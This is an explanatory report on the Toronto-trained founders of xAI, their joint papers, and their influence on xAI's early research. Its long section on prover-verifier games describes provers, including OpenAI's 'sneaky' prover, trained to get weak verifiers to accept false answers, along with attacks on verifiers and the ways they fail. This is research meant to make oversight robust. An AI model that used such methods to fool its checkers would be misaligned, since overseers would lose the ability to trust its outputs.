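# Guodong Zhang and the University of Toronto researchers among xAI's founders

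## Who were the Toronto researchers among xAI's founders, and how were they connected?

xAI is the artificial-intelligence company that Elon Musk launched in July 2023, and the maker of Grok, a family of language models and the chatbot that runs on them. Musk founded it with eleven researchers and engineers. Three of them had come through the University of Toronto: Guodong Zhang, Jimmy Ba and Yuhuai Wu, who goes by Tony. These three, the "Toronto founders" from here on, had written papers with one another before they joined the company, and all three left it in early 2026.

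Musk and Jared Birchall, who runs Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023. Its website appeared on July 12 with the stated goal to "understand the true nature of the universe" and the names of twelve men, including Musk. The company revealed almost nothing at launch beyond its team and the team's past achievements (Silicon Republic, 2023).

Most of the founders had worked at Google. Beltran (2023), in *xAI org chart*, identified the former employers of every founder except Ba. Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss, Toby Pohlen and Zhang had worked at DeepMind, Google's London-based AI laboratory, and Christian Szegedy, Zihang Dai and Wu had worked elsewhere in Google. Kyle Kosic came from OpenAI, where Babuschkin had also spent nearly two years. Greg Yang came from Microsoft's research arm and Ross Nordeen from Tesla. Ba came from Toronto, where he was a professor.

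### Three careers

Ba had been at the university the longest. By his own account, he took his undergraduate degree there in 2011 and his master's in 2014, under Brendan Frey and Ruslan Salakhutdinov, and then a PhD under Geoffrey Hinton, whose group set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network. The university hired Ba as an assistant professor in 2018. He was already well known for Adam, a method he and Diederik Kingma devised for adjusting a neural network's parameters during training. Metz and McBride (2023), in *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft*, reported that the Adam paper had 95,460 citations, the most of any in artificial intelligence, and counted Ba among the best-known people on the new team.

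Ba did not resign his chair to join Musk. The head of the computer science department told Metz and McBride that he was on leave, and according to The Varsity, the university's student newspaper, he went on supervising graduate students throughout his time at xAI. The newspaper also describes him as a former AI research fellow at Meta, which probably turns a scholarship into a job. Facebook Research's *Jimmy Lei Ba* profile has him as a 2016 fellow who was then a third-year doctoral student at Toronto, and CIFAR's *Jimmy Ba* page records a "Facebook Graduate Student Fellowship" for 2016 to 2018. (CIFAR is a Canadian research organisation that funds chairs in AI; Ba has held one since 2018.)

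Ba's chair was at the Vector Institute, an independent non-profit AI research institute in Toronto. People affiliated with Vector tend to have a university affiliation too. The Vector Institute's *Jimmy Ba* page lists him as a faculty member of the institute, on leave, and as an assistant professor at the university. Hinton has been its unpaid chief scientific adviser since January 2017, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (2024), and doctoral students also list Vector as an affiliation on their papers. Because so many of Toronto's machine-learning researchers belong to Vector, a shared affiliation is weak evidence of a close working relationship, and supervision and joint papers are better evidence.

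Zhang graduated with a PhD in June 2023, the month before xAI's launch. In a university interview marking his graduation, *The future of AI is in good hands* (Goldberg, 2023), he named his adviser as Roger Grosse, a Toronto computer scientist who studies how neural networks behave as they train. He mentioned Hinton only as an inspiration, saying that the 2012 results of Hinton's students were part of what drew him to Toronto.

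Press accounts disagree about who supervised Wu. According to the AI-generated digest accompanying Caixin Global's *Chinese Engineers Emerge as Prized Assets in Silicon Valley’s AI Race* (2025), he studied under Hinton, whereas The Varsity calls him Ba's former student. Wu's own page, the best source, lists two PhD advisers, Grosse and Ba. The Varsity was therefore right about Ba but left out Grosse, and the Hinton claim looks like a mistake, perhaps a confusion with Ba, whom Hinton did supervise. Wu is also missing from Hinton's own list of graduate students, which includes Ba and Cem Anil, but this is weaker evidence because the list covers only current students and is badly out of date, with Ba still on it.

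Neither Wu nor Zhang moved to xAI straight from the university. Wu was a postdoc at Stanford with Percy Liang and Jay McClelland, and worked at Google on the N2Formal team. Szegedy, another future xAI founder, led that team.

There is less evidence about Zhang, and the two accounts of his background differ. Metz and McBride, writing on the day of the launch, called him a Toronto academic who had interned at DeepMind. Four months later, Beltran described him as a former DeepMind research scientist who had also interned at Google Brain, another Google AI group at the time. The accounts are compatible, because students often move from an internship to a staff job before they formally graduate, and Beltran's is more detailed. It seems safe to say that Zhang came from DeepMind, but how long he had been on its staff is much less clear.

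The Varsity adds that Wu and Zhang "had both worked briefly at Microsoft and OpenAI" before xAI. Neither company appears in Wu's summary of his career or in Beltran's entries for the two men. Internships might explain the claim, but Wu and Zhang should still be described as coming from Google and DeepMind. The newspaper also dates both doctorates to 2023, which fits Zhang but is hard to reconcile with Wu's career, since he had already held the Stanford position and the Google job by that summer.

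### The joint papers

Ba's publication list, which runs to 2022, includes no paper co-written by all three founders. They wrote in pairs, and some pairs wrote far more papers together than others.

Ba and Wu worked together most. Ba lists seven papers with Wu between 2017 and 2021, beginning with ACKTR, an algorithm for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). In 2017 Ba still held his graduate fellowship and had not yet become a professor, so the two were apparently fellow students before Ba was Wu's adviser. The author order on the later papers looks more like supervision. Ba is last on four of the six, and machine-learning papers usually list the senior researcher last.

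Two of the later papers, INT and LIME, are about mathematical reasoning. LIME's last author is Szegedy, one of xAI's founders from Google, so he had already published with two of the Toronto founders two years before the launch.

Zhang and Ba wrote the "follow-the-ridge" paper of 2020 with Yuanhao Wang. It presents a method for minimax problems, in which one player tries to minimise the quantity that the other tries to maximise. Zhang and Ba also wrote a study of noise in neural network training with four other people. Ba's list has three entries with those six names and closely related titles, which are most likely versions of a single paper. Grosse, Zhang's supervisor, is not an author of either work, so Zhang and Ba's connection did not depend entirely on him. The M. Zhang who wrote the 2019 Lookahead optimizer paper with Ba and Hinton is a different person.

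Zhang and Wu have one paper in common, *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse, 2021). It proposed a training set-up in which an untrusted network generates arguments for an answer and a weaker, trusted network learns when to accept it. All four authors gave their affiliation as the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. Anil is listed first, and the correspondence addresses are Anil's and Grosse's. The two future xAI founders were middle authors, which is a reason to be cautious about treating the paper as an early version of an xAI idea.

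| Founders | Paper | Year | Other authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and Wu | *Scalable Trust-Region Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (ACKTR) | 2017 | Mansimov, Liao, Grosse |
| Ba and Wu | *ACTRCE* | 2019 | Chan, Kiros, Fidler |
| Ba and Wu | *The Scattering Compositional Learner* | 2020 | Dong, Grosse |
| Ba and Wu | *Neural Theorem Proving on Inequality Problems* | 2020 | Jiang, Grosse |
| Ba and Wu | *INT* | 2021 | Jiang, Grosse |
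| Ba and Wu | *LIME* | 2021 | Rabe, Li, Grosse, Szegedy |
| Ba and Wu | *Efficient Statistical Tests* | 2021 | Jia, Nezhadarya |
| Zhang and Ba | *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally* ("follow-the-ridge") | 2020 | Wang |
| Zhang and Ba | *An Empirical Study of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Structured Covariance Noise* | 2020 | Wen, Luk, Gazeau, Chan |
| Zhang and Wu | The prover-verifier paper by Anil and colleagues | 2021 | Anil, Grosse |

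Grosse connects the three, though he did not join xAI. He advised Zhang, co-supervised Wu with Ba, and had been writing papers with Ba since 2015. He would also be at the centre of a network based only on publications.

At least five of the eight founders from outside the Toronto group had already written papers with Ba or Wu. Ba wrote a 2022 paper on how neural networks learn features with Greg Yang, then at Microsoft. Wu lists the 2019 paper on AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft II, among his publications. Babuschkin was one of its leading authors, and Kroiss and Pohlen were among the many others. Wu also published repeatedly with Szegedy while at Google.

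### Who went to xAI, and who did not

Grosse remains a professor at Toronto and also works at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and competes directly with xAI. Grosse describes the job as member of technical staff on the Alignment Science team, which studies how to keep AI systems in line with human intentions. Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse* entry, for a fellowship awarded in 2024, lists both institutions, so the Anthropic job began that year at the latest. Anil, whose doctorate Grosse and Hinton supervised, became a research scientist on the same Anthropic team. Grosse and Anil thus joined Anthropic, while their two co-authors on the prover-verifier paper joined xAI.

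There is very little evidence about how the researchers were recruited. The Varsity reported in March 2026 that Ba was one of the first people Musk approached about the project in 2023. The article gives no source for this claim, and neither Musk nor Ba answered the newspaper's request for comment. The claim is plausible given Ba's reputation, but there is no comparable account of how Wu or Zhang came to join.

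The papers show that these researchers knew each other and had worked together, but not how they came to join xAI. Ba may have called his former student Wu, and one of them may have brought in Zhang. Co-authorship is a rather poor guide to who would join. Wu lists three papers with Anil from 2021 and 2022, including Google's work on the mathematical language model Minerva, and only one with Zhang, but Zhang became a founder of xAI and Anil went to Anthropic.

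Wu and Zhang seem at least as likely to have heard about the project from colleagues at Google or DeepMind as through Toronto. Seven of the eleven founders had worked at Google or DeepMind, more than twice the number who had come through Toronto. Wu had worked in Szegedy's team, and Zhang had worked at DeepMind, as had Babuschkin, Kroiss and Pohlen. Either man could also have heard about the project directly from Musk's side.

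The timing of Zhang's decision is a little clearer. On June 2, 2023, about three months after Musk incorporated the company and forty days before the launch, the university published the interview in which Zhang told Goldberg that he would be working in industry on large language models, but did not name the employer.

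## What had they worked on in Toronto?

Much of what the Toronto founders published before xAI is about how neural networks train and how to get them to do mathematics. The 2021 prover-verifier paper, their only one about how a weak network can check a strong one's answers, has the most direct bearing on AI safety. Not all of the work was purely Toronto's, since Zhang did his main study of training as a student researcher at Google, and Wu's later papers on mathematics date from his time at Google and Stanford.

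### Training dynamics

A neural network learns in small steps. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient (the direction in which changing the parameters increases the error fastest), and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. The basic version is called stochastic gradient descent. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives each parameter its own step size by dividing a running average of its recent gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) rescales the inputs to a layer's neurons using their mean and standard deviation on a single training example, so the computation doesn't depend on the batch size.

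A larger batch gives a less noisy gradient, and many chips can share the extra work, so larger batches make training faster up to a point. In *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019) studied where that point lies and how it depends on the optimizer. They mainly used the noisy quadratic model, a simplified version of training that can be solved by hand. Others had already used this model, including Wu and Grosse in a 2018 paper.

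In the model, each parameter has a best value, and E is its expected squared distance from that value. The curvature h measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameter moves away, a is the learning rate (the size of the steps), c is the variance of the gradient noise from one example, and B is the batch size. One training step turns E into

(1 − ah)²E + a²c/B

Take h = c = 1 and a = 0.1. The first term multiplies the error by 0.81 at every step, whatever the batch size, and the second adds 0.01/B of fresh noise. The two balance at an error of about 0.053/B, and training at that learning rate cannot get below this floor. (Zhang and colleagues state the floor as a loss, which here is half the squared error, or 0.026/B.)

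Suppose the error starts at 1 and the target is 0.01. With a batch of 1, the run never reaches the target. A batch of 10 takes 26 steps, a batch of 100 takes 23, and no batch size can do it in fewer than 22. Going from 10 examples to 100 saves three steps but takes nearly nine times the computation. Larger batches help only when noise, rather than the shrinking factor, keeps the error high.

In practice, people retune the learning rate when they change the batch size. For small a, the floor is roughly proportional to a/B, so doubling the batch allows double the learning rate at the same floor, which halves the number of steps. This stops working when the learning rate gets close to the value at which training becomes unstable. Beyond the batch size where this happens, called the "critical batch size", adding more examples brings rapidly diminishing returns.

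A real network has many directions with different curvatures. Zhang and colleagues gave their model 10,000 of them, with the steepest 10,000 times as curved as the flattest. A learning rate that is safe for the steepest direction makes very slow progress along the flattest. Momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, speeds up the slow directions but also raises the noise floor. At small batch sizes it is equivalent to plain gradient descent with a higher learning rate, and since noise already limits the learning rate there, it brings no benefit. At large batch sizes it reduces the number of steps. Preconditioning, which rescales the gradient to even out the curvatures, raises the critical batch size further, and in the model it also helps slightly at small batch sizes. Adam is a mild form of preconditioning, and K-FAC, devised by James Martens and Grosse, is a stronger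 one.

They then tested these predictions on five real network architectures, tuning every optimizer separately at every batch size. K-FAC had the largest critical batch size in all cases, and momentum made no difference at small batches, as predicted. Adam and K-FAC saved steps at the smallest batches in some tasks but not in others. This is good agreement for a model that runs in seconds. But the networks were small. The only language model was a transformer, the design behind today's language models, with two layers. The noisy quadratic model also leaves out overfitting, because it assumes an endless supply of fresh data. Researchers are still working on the question, for example in *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026).

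### Mathematical reasoning

Wu's Toronto papers on mathematics are mostly about formal proof, in which a computer program checks every step against exact logical rules and so rejects arguments that are plausible but wrong. Formal proofs are slow to write, so machine learning models have few to learn from. INT and LIME, which Wu wrote with Ba, Grosse and others, get around this shortage with synthetic data.

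In *INT*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2020) built a generator that turns a trivial statement such as a = a into a theorem that is harder to prove by applying a chosen sequence of axioms. Because they controlled the sequence, they could test whether a network had learnt to prove theorems in general or only those of a familiar pattern. Transformers trained on 100 axiom sequences proved 93.2% of theorems built from those sequences but only 10.0% of theorems built from others. Training on 5,000 sequences raised the success rate on unfamiliar ones to 91.8%.

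In *LIME*, Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2021) first trained a network on strings of meaningless symbols instead of mathematics. Each exercise was built from a rule, a substitution and the resulting string, and the network had to work out one of the three from the other two. About two hours of this training on a single graphics chip raised the network's later accuracy at supplying missing steps in formal proofs from 20.4% to 26.9%.

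At Google, Wu turned to autoformalization, the translation of mathematics written in ordinary language into a form that a proof checker can read. If this worked well, the whole mathematical literature could become training data. In *Autoformalization with Large Language Models*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model trained on code, a few examples and had it translate competition problems for the proof checker Isabelle. They inspected 150 translations and judged 38 perfect.

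Someone still had to do that inspection, because a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the formal statement means the same as the original. Even human translators get this wrong. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) notes reports of wrong translations and unprovable theorems in miniF2F, a widely used benchmark that people formalized by hand.

Minerva, Google's mathematical language model, did not use formal language. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022), which Wu and Anil co-wrote, describes how the team took a general language model and trained it further on web pages and papers full of mathematics. Minerva scored 50.3% on MATH, a set of school competition problems, when the team sampled 64 solutions to each problem and took the most common answer. The best published score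 had been 6.9%, although an OpenAI model that the team tested reached 19.1%. The team counted a solution as correct if its final answer was correct, however poor the reasoning. A high score therefore did not mean that Minerva's arguments were reliable, and a reader who did not already know the answer had no proof checker to verify the solution.

### The prover-verifier game

Anil and colleagues had addressed a version of this problem a year earlier. They started from interactive proofs, an idea from computational complexity theory in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a trusted verifier with limited computing power. They used neural networks for both. The prover receives a yes-or-no problem and sends a message about it. The verifier, which may have access to only part of the problem, uses the message to estimate the probability that the answer is yes. Training rewards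 the verifier for answering correctly and the prover for getting it to answer yes, so the two rewards conflict only when the true answer is no.

Write x for the problem, z for the prover's message, y for the true answer (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p for the probability that the verifier assigns to an answer. Each network has a loss, a quantity that training tries to reduce, and both losses are averages over many problems:

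- verifier's loss: −log p(y | x, z)
- prover's loss: −log p(1 | x, z)

If the verifier gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the true answer is yes, the prover's and verifier's losses are both about 0.11. If the true answer is no, the prover's loss is still 0.11 but the verifier's is 2.3.

Training is meant to produce a verifier that is complete and sound. It is complete if some prover can always convince it when the answer is yes, and sound if no prover can ever convince it when the answer is no. Soundness is much harder to establish by experiment, because it must hold even against provers that nobody has trained.

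Whether the game leads to such a verifier depends on the order of play. A network moves by committing to a strategy, meaning a fixed set of parameters and so a fixed response to every input. The prover can commit first, or the verifier, or both together, and the problem can come before, between or after their moves, which gives eight orderings. Anil and colleagues worked out for each ordering whether its equilibria, the outcomes from which neither player gains by deviating, are exactly the sound and complete protocols.

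| Order of events | Are the equilibria exactly the sound and complete protocols? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, prover, problem | Yes | None |
| Verifier, problem, prover | Yes | None |
| Both together, problem | No | Coordination |
| Prover, verifier, problem | No | Flood-the-zone |
| Prover, problem, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, prover, verifier | No | Trivial verifier |
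| Problem, verifier, prover | No | Trivial verifier |
| Problem, both together | No | Trivial verifier |

If the problem is known before the verifier commits to a strategy, the verifier can always give the right answer to that one problem. This trivial verifier has zero loss but has learnt nothing about checking.

Flood-the-zone happens when the prover commits first and the problem comes last. Suppose the correct answer is yes half the time. If the prover's messages reveal the truth, the verifier's best reply is to reject every false case with certainty, which makes the prover's loss infinite. If the prover always sends the same message, the verifier can do no better than assign 50% to each answer, and the prover's loss is only about 0.69, so the prover does best by giving no information. The name comes from the political tactic of spreading so much disinformation that people cannot tell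 what is true.

Letting the verifier commit first removes this incentive. Once the verifier commits to accepting only valid proofs, no message can help the prover in the false cases, and its best move in the true cases is to send a valid proof. If both commit at the same time, the good protocols are still equilibria, but so is an outcome where the verifier ignores every message and the prover sends noise. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so Anil and colleagues call it a coordination problem.

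In their experiments, however, they trained the two networks as if both moved at the same time, because working out how the prover would respond to each change in the verifier takes a lot of computation. The theory therefore did not guarantee a good result, so they needed to test the trained verifiers separately.

#### The two experiments

The binary erasure channel is about as simple as a task can be. The input is one bit, which the verifier cannot see, and the prover always argues that the bit is 1 by sending one of 16 tokens. One token is available only when the bit is 1, another only when it is 0, and the rest in either case. The right protocol is to accept the token reserved for 1 and reject everything else. For this task Anil and colleagues could also prove that ordinary gradient descent finds the protocol, provided that the verifier learns much faster than the prover. (The networks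 used both Adam and layer normalization.)

In FindThePlus, the input is a 10 × 10 image of red and blue pixels containing a single plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can examine only small parts of the image, so it relies on the prover's message to know where to look. After training, the prover sent the location of the blue plus if there was one. Otherwise, it sent the location of the patch that looked most like a blue plus, and the verifier rejected it.

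The verifier could have reached high accuracy in training without checking anything, by picking up some accidental feature of the prover's messages that happened to go with the right answer. Anil and colleagues therefore froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further against it and then by optimising the messages without a prover network. On the erasure task the frozen verifier scored 1.0 against both attacks. On FindThePlus it scored 1.0 against the retrained prover and 0.99 against the optimised messages. Verifiers that had trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0.0 every time.

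The paper labels these scores "precision" in its tables and main text, but the captions above the tables also use "specificity", which is a different measure. Precision is the share of the verifier's "yes" answers that are right, and specificity is the share of false cases that it rejects. The cooperative verifiers also had a recall of 1.0, so they accepted every true case. With equal numbers of true and false cases, a verifier that accepts everything has a precision of 0.5 and a specificity of 0. A score of 0.0 therefore can't be precision but makes sense as specificity, and the 0.99 probably means that about one false case in a hundred was accepted.

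The difference between 0.99 and 0.0 is large enough to show that the adversarial incentive matters. The FindThePlus figures are somewhat flattering, though, because they come from the best of four training runs, at the checkpoint where the verifier did best against optimised messages, and its performance fluctuated throughout training. Both are toy tasks for which a person can easily state the right protocol in advance. The attacks also cannot rule out a false proof that the optimiser failed to find. Anil and colleagues acknowledged this, and warned that a system deployed before training had reached an equilibrium might behave unexpectedly. Their work does not guarantee that training a large network would reach one.

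### What became of the idea

The main attempt to scale it up came from OpenAI. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) credited Anil and colleagues with first connecting these games to AI alignment and applied a modified version to grade-school mathematics. The prover was a GPT-4-family model that wrote full solutions, and the verifier was much smaller, about a thousandth of the prover's size in the main runs. The prover earned reward for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Each round began with a new verifier, trained partly on the provers' output from earlier rounds.

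They wanted to know whether solutions that a small model can check are also easier for people to check, so they gave contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model became accurate, but its solutions grew long and eventually almost unintelligible, and the contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately. When training used the game, the contractors' accuracy on the helpful prover's solutions rose from round to round. By the end, they were about as accurate as they had been on the starting model's solutions, and the prover had become much more accurate than that model. In a pilot with design flaws, the contractors also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes. That would suggest that small models and hurried people have similar blind spots, but the result deserves less weight because of the flaws.

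This goes well beyond finding a plus sign, and it supports using prover-verifier games for scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people or weaker systems judge the work of more capable ones. The method still depended on problems with known answers, and it failed when the verifier was a ten-thousandth of the prover's size or when the two were equally large. As in 2021, training was not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The helpful prover's solutions were more legible but less accurate than those of a model trained for correctness alone, a tradeoff Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax." Kim and Lee (2026) put the two accuracies at 60% and 80% in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*.

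Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, tried to remove the tax by splitting the prover in two. One model solves the problem, and a second "translator" rewrites the solution in checkable form without changing the answer. On a similar set of problems, the solver got 57.0% right, the translator's rewritten solutions were 56.9% correct, and a prover trained in the ordinary game got 22.3%. The translator therefore preserves accuracy, but Kim and Lee ran no human tests, so we don't know whether it makes solutions easier for people to follow. They suggest that the ordinary prover may have done badly partly because it had no room to reason before writing its proof, so the gap probably overstates the advantage of splitting the job.

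Other researchers have developed the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day's *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) extended the game to several provers and verifiers exchanging messages. This framework includes AI debate, in which models argue opposing sides before a judge. Amit and colleagues took a different approach with Self-Proving Models (2025). As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes it, people specify a fixed verifier by hand, and it questions the model about every answer while the model is in use. This makes it possible to require soundness against every possible prover, which is difficult with a learned verifier, but someone first has to know how to write the verifier. By 2026, researchers working on related problems were also relating their methods to the game. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) places its method for learning to check a model's reasoning in this literature,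 and *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) treats a model that searches for evidence and a model that answers from it as a lightweight prover and verifier.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews work on prover-verifier games from Anil and colleagues to 2025 and cites no xAI paper. But the review is short, and a company can use a training method without publishing anything about it, so it remains unclear whether xAI ever worked on these games.

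## How far did the Toronto work shape xAI's early research agenda and working style?

The founders described their plans in a live audio discussion on Twitter on July 14, 2023, two days after xAI's website appeared. The transcript on Readwise, a reading app, is machine-generated (it turns "Guodong" into "Squadron") and identifies speakers only during the introductions, so most of the later remarks can't be attributed with certainty unless another source confirms the speaker.

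Zhang introduced himself as someone who trains neural networks and said he would focus on that at xAI too. He wanted to understand how models behave and scale as well as to train good ones. At DeepMind he had led the optimization side of "German projects", as the transcript has it. This is almost certainly Gemini, Google's family of large language models, so he had already moved from the small networks of his Toronto papers to training on an industrial scale.

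Wu wanted to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics. He pointed to two projects from 2022, Minerva and autoformalization, and said the new company was pushing "almost a hybrid approach" of the two. Combining them is attractive because a proof checker could catch the errors in Minerva's reasoning. Ba had a much broader ambition, to build general-purpose problem-solving machines that would help humanity with its most difficult challenges. Almost any AI company could adopt that aim, so it is a poor guide to what Ba in particular brought.

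None of the three said much about safety in his introduction. But a month earlier, in his interview with Goldberg, Zhang had called AI safety one of the most important problems of the day. He said that AI systems had to align with human values and remain under human control, and that the public should help regulate them because misuse could be catastrophic.

### The methods xAI took credit for

On its launch page, xAI (2023) credited the team collectively with nine methods and discoveries, without saying who had done what. The founders' publications identify most of the contributors.

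| Credit | What it is | Founders behind it | Where they did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | An optimizer | Ba | Toronto |
| Layer Normalization | Rescaling a layer's inputs, one example at a time | Ba | Toronto |
| Batch Normalization | Rescaling a layer's inputs across a batch | Szegedy | Google |
| Adversarial examples | Slightly altered inputs that fool a network | Szegedy | Google |
| Transformer-XL | A transformer that carries information from one stretch of text to the next | Dai | Carnegie Mellon and Google |
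| Autoformalization | Translating ordinary mathematics into formal language | Wu and Szegedy | Google |
| Memorizing Transformer | A transformer that looks up what it read earlier | Wu and Szegedy | Google |
| Batch Size Scaling | Probably the effect of batch size on training | Probably Zhang | Google, while a Toronto student |
| μTransfer | Carrying training settings over from a small network to a large one | Yang and Babuschkin | Microsoft and OpenAI |

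The Toronto founders probably contributed to five of the nine, but only Ba's two came out of the university. By 2023 both were standard. A new laboratory would have used Adam or one of its variants regardless of whom it hired, so finding them in Grok would not be evidence that Ba had shaped it.

xAI gave no author for "Batch Size Scaling", and no standard method goes by that name. The obvious candidate is Zhang's 2019 study of which optimizers help at which batch sizes. None of the other founders was known for work on that question. Zhang was also clearly proud of it: he told Goldberg that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI had used his work on the noisy quadratic model in training their latest models. (That is his own account, and the university's article quotes nobody from those companies.) The identification is very likely right, but it remains an inference.

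### Training large models

The case for Toronto's influence is strongest in optimization, because Zhang had already done a body of research on it when he joined xAI, and it became his job there. However, Yang brought related work from Microsoft, and there is better evidence that xAI used Yang's work.

The best learning rate for a small network is usually wrong for a larger one, and finding the right one by trial and error on the large network can cost more than a company can afford. Yang worked out how to adjust a network's starting parameters and learning rates as the network gets wider, so that the best settings stay roughly the same. A developer can then tune a small network and copy the settings to the large one. Zhang's noisy quadratic model has a similar purpose. It uses little compute to predict how an expensive training run will go, but it deals with batch sizes and optimizers instead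 of width.

By April 2024, xAI was one of the few developers that had publicly adopted Yang's approach. Babuschkin was one of Yang's co-authors on μTransfer, according to the reference list of *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), so two founders brought the method with them, and neither came from Toronto. Yang kept publishing theory after the launch, including *Tensor Programs VI* (October 2023), which extends the analysis from very wide networks to very deep ones.

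Zhang's methods have left no comparable public trace in Grok, but this is only weak evidence that xAI didn't use them, because batch-size decisions rarely leave one. When xAI released Grok-1 in March 2024, it published the model's weights and architecture, which do not reveal the batch size or how the team chose it.

Other people also ran important parts of the training. Juntang Zhuang, who came from OpenAI, led pretraining (the long first stage of training, on large amounts of text) for Grok-2 mini, a smaller 2024 model, according to Zhuang's own page. Kroiss, another founder from DeepMind, was leading the pretraining team by the time he left in 2026, The Next Web (2026) reported. Zhang's expertise probably affected how xAI trained its models, but nobody has documented a specific decision he made.

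### Mathematics as a starting point

At the launch, Szegedy swapped places with Wu and spoke just before him, about mathematics. He had spent seven years trying to build an AI as good at mathematics as any human. He thought high-level mathematical reasoning would show that an AI understood things rather than merely imitating people, and that it would eventually help with programming and physics.

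Later in the discussion, someone asked about the tendency of language models to make things up. A speaker the transcript does not identify answered that xAI had hired experts in reasoning, especially in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Once the models could reason about mathematics, the team would try to extend the ability to "fuzzier areas" with no mathematical truth to check against.

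This plan reappeared in xAI's *Announcing Grok*, published on November 3, 2023, which listed formal verification "for safety, reliability, and grounding" as one of five research directions. The company planned to develop its models' reasoning in unambiguous situations, where it could test the models without human feedback. Its immediate goal was to give formal guarantees that code was correct, particularly for the parts of AI safety that allow such proofs.

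xAI's plan looks more like the later work at Google than the work at Toronto, where Wu began. *A Survey on Deep Learning for Theorem Proving* (2024) does cite INT, Wu's benchmark with Jiang, Ba and Grosse. But Szegedy was a co-author of the main autoformalization paper, while Ba and Grosse were not. Szegedy also wrote "A promising path towards autoformalization and general artificial intelligence" on his own, and its title fits xAI's plan well. *Lean-STaR* (2024) cites that paper along with STaR, a method Wu developed with researchers at Stanford. In STaR, a language model writes out its reasoning on many problems and then trains on the attempts that reached the right answer. By the time of the launch, Wu had work from three institutions to draw on, and Szegedy has at least as good a claim as Wu to the formal side of the plan.

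The first Grok model was not notably better at mathematics than its rivals. xAI compared them on GSM8k, a set of school word problems; MATH, a set of harder problems; and the 2023 Hungarian national high school exam.

| Model | GSM8k | MATH | Hungarian exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-0 (prototype) | 56.8% | 15.7% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.1% | 23.5% | 41% |
| Grok-1 | 62.9% | 23.9% | 59% |
| Claude 2 | 88.0% | not given | 55% |
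| GPT-4 | 92.0% | 42.5% | 68% |

Grok-1 matched GPT-3.5 on MATH. Minerva had scored about twice as high the year before, helped by specialised training and many attempts at each problem. Grok-1 had a clear lead over GPT-3.5 in programming, scoring 63.2% to 48.1% on a standard coding test.

xAI added the Hungarian exam because its models might have seen the public benchmarks during training, whereas the exam came out after the company had collected its data. Here Grok-1 beat Claude 2, which had been 25 points ahead on GSM8k. Perhaps the public benchmarks flattered Claude 2, but this was a single exam that xAI had marked itself, so a four-point lead means little. In any case, none of the three tests required a formal proof.

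The closest thing to a published result is "Don't Trust: Verify", a paper by Jin Peng Zhou, Szegedy, Wu and three others that *Lean-STaR* had cited by July 2024. It uses autoformalization to check a language model's answers to math problems, which is close to the hybrid Wu had described. Two of those three, Charles Staats and Wenda Li, had worked with Wu and Szegedy on the original autoformalization paper, so the project may well have begun before xAI existed.

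### The other research directions

xAI put scalable oversight first on its list. People find it hard to give accurate feedback on long programs or complicated reasoning, so the company wanted its models to help by looking up references, checking intermediate steps with outside tools and asking a person when necessary. This is the item that most resembles the 2021 prover-verifier paper by Anil, Zhang, Wu and Grosse. The two have the same aim, but xAI described no prover that learns to persuade and no verifier that learns to resist it.

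xAI could easily have arrived at scalable oversight without Zhang or Wu, because the aim was already widely shared. A week before xAI's launch, OpenAI had announced a team to work out how to supervise systems much smarter than people, with 20% of the company's computing power.

Another direction was adversarial robustness, or making AI systems harder to fool. xAI was especially interested in the robustness of language models, the reward models that score their output during training, and monitoring systems. Anil and colleagues had similarly attacked their own verifiers, but Szegedy, one of the discoverers of adversarial examples, is a more obvious source of this interest.

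The last two directions, long documents and images, were the ones that visibly reached users. Grok-1.5, announced in March 2024, could take in about 128,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) at once, and xAI added vision in April, according to its own timeline. xAI does not appear to have published its own paper on scalable oversight, formal verification or adversarial robustness by the end of 2024, though it may have worked on them privately.

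### A small team with a lot of computing power

At the launch, Babuschkin said that computing power per person had been a good indicator of success in all his earlier projects, so he wanted a fairly small team of experts with plenty of resources and the freedom to try their ideas. PYMNTS's *Musk's Giant-Killing AI Project Is Starting Small With Huge Goals* credited Musk with the small-team plan, but two later speakers in the launch discussion attributed these points to "Igor".

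Babuschkin's earlier projects, such as AlphaStar at DeepMind and GPT-3.5 at OpenAI, needed far more computing power than a university group could normally get. There is no sign that xAI's practice of working at that scale came from Toronto.

Another speaker added that the team already had a culture of iterating quickly and challenging one another's ideas, and wanted to release products. Hawley's *Elon Musk Launches xAI to Solve the Universe's Biggest Mysteries* identified this person only as "one team member". Musk similarly said that, in his experience at Tesla and SpaceX, the pace of innovation was the real defence against competitors.

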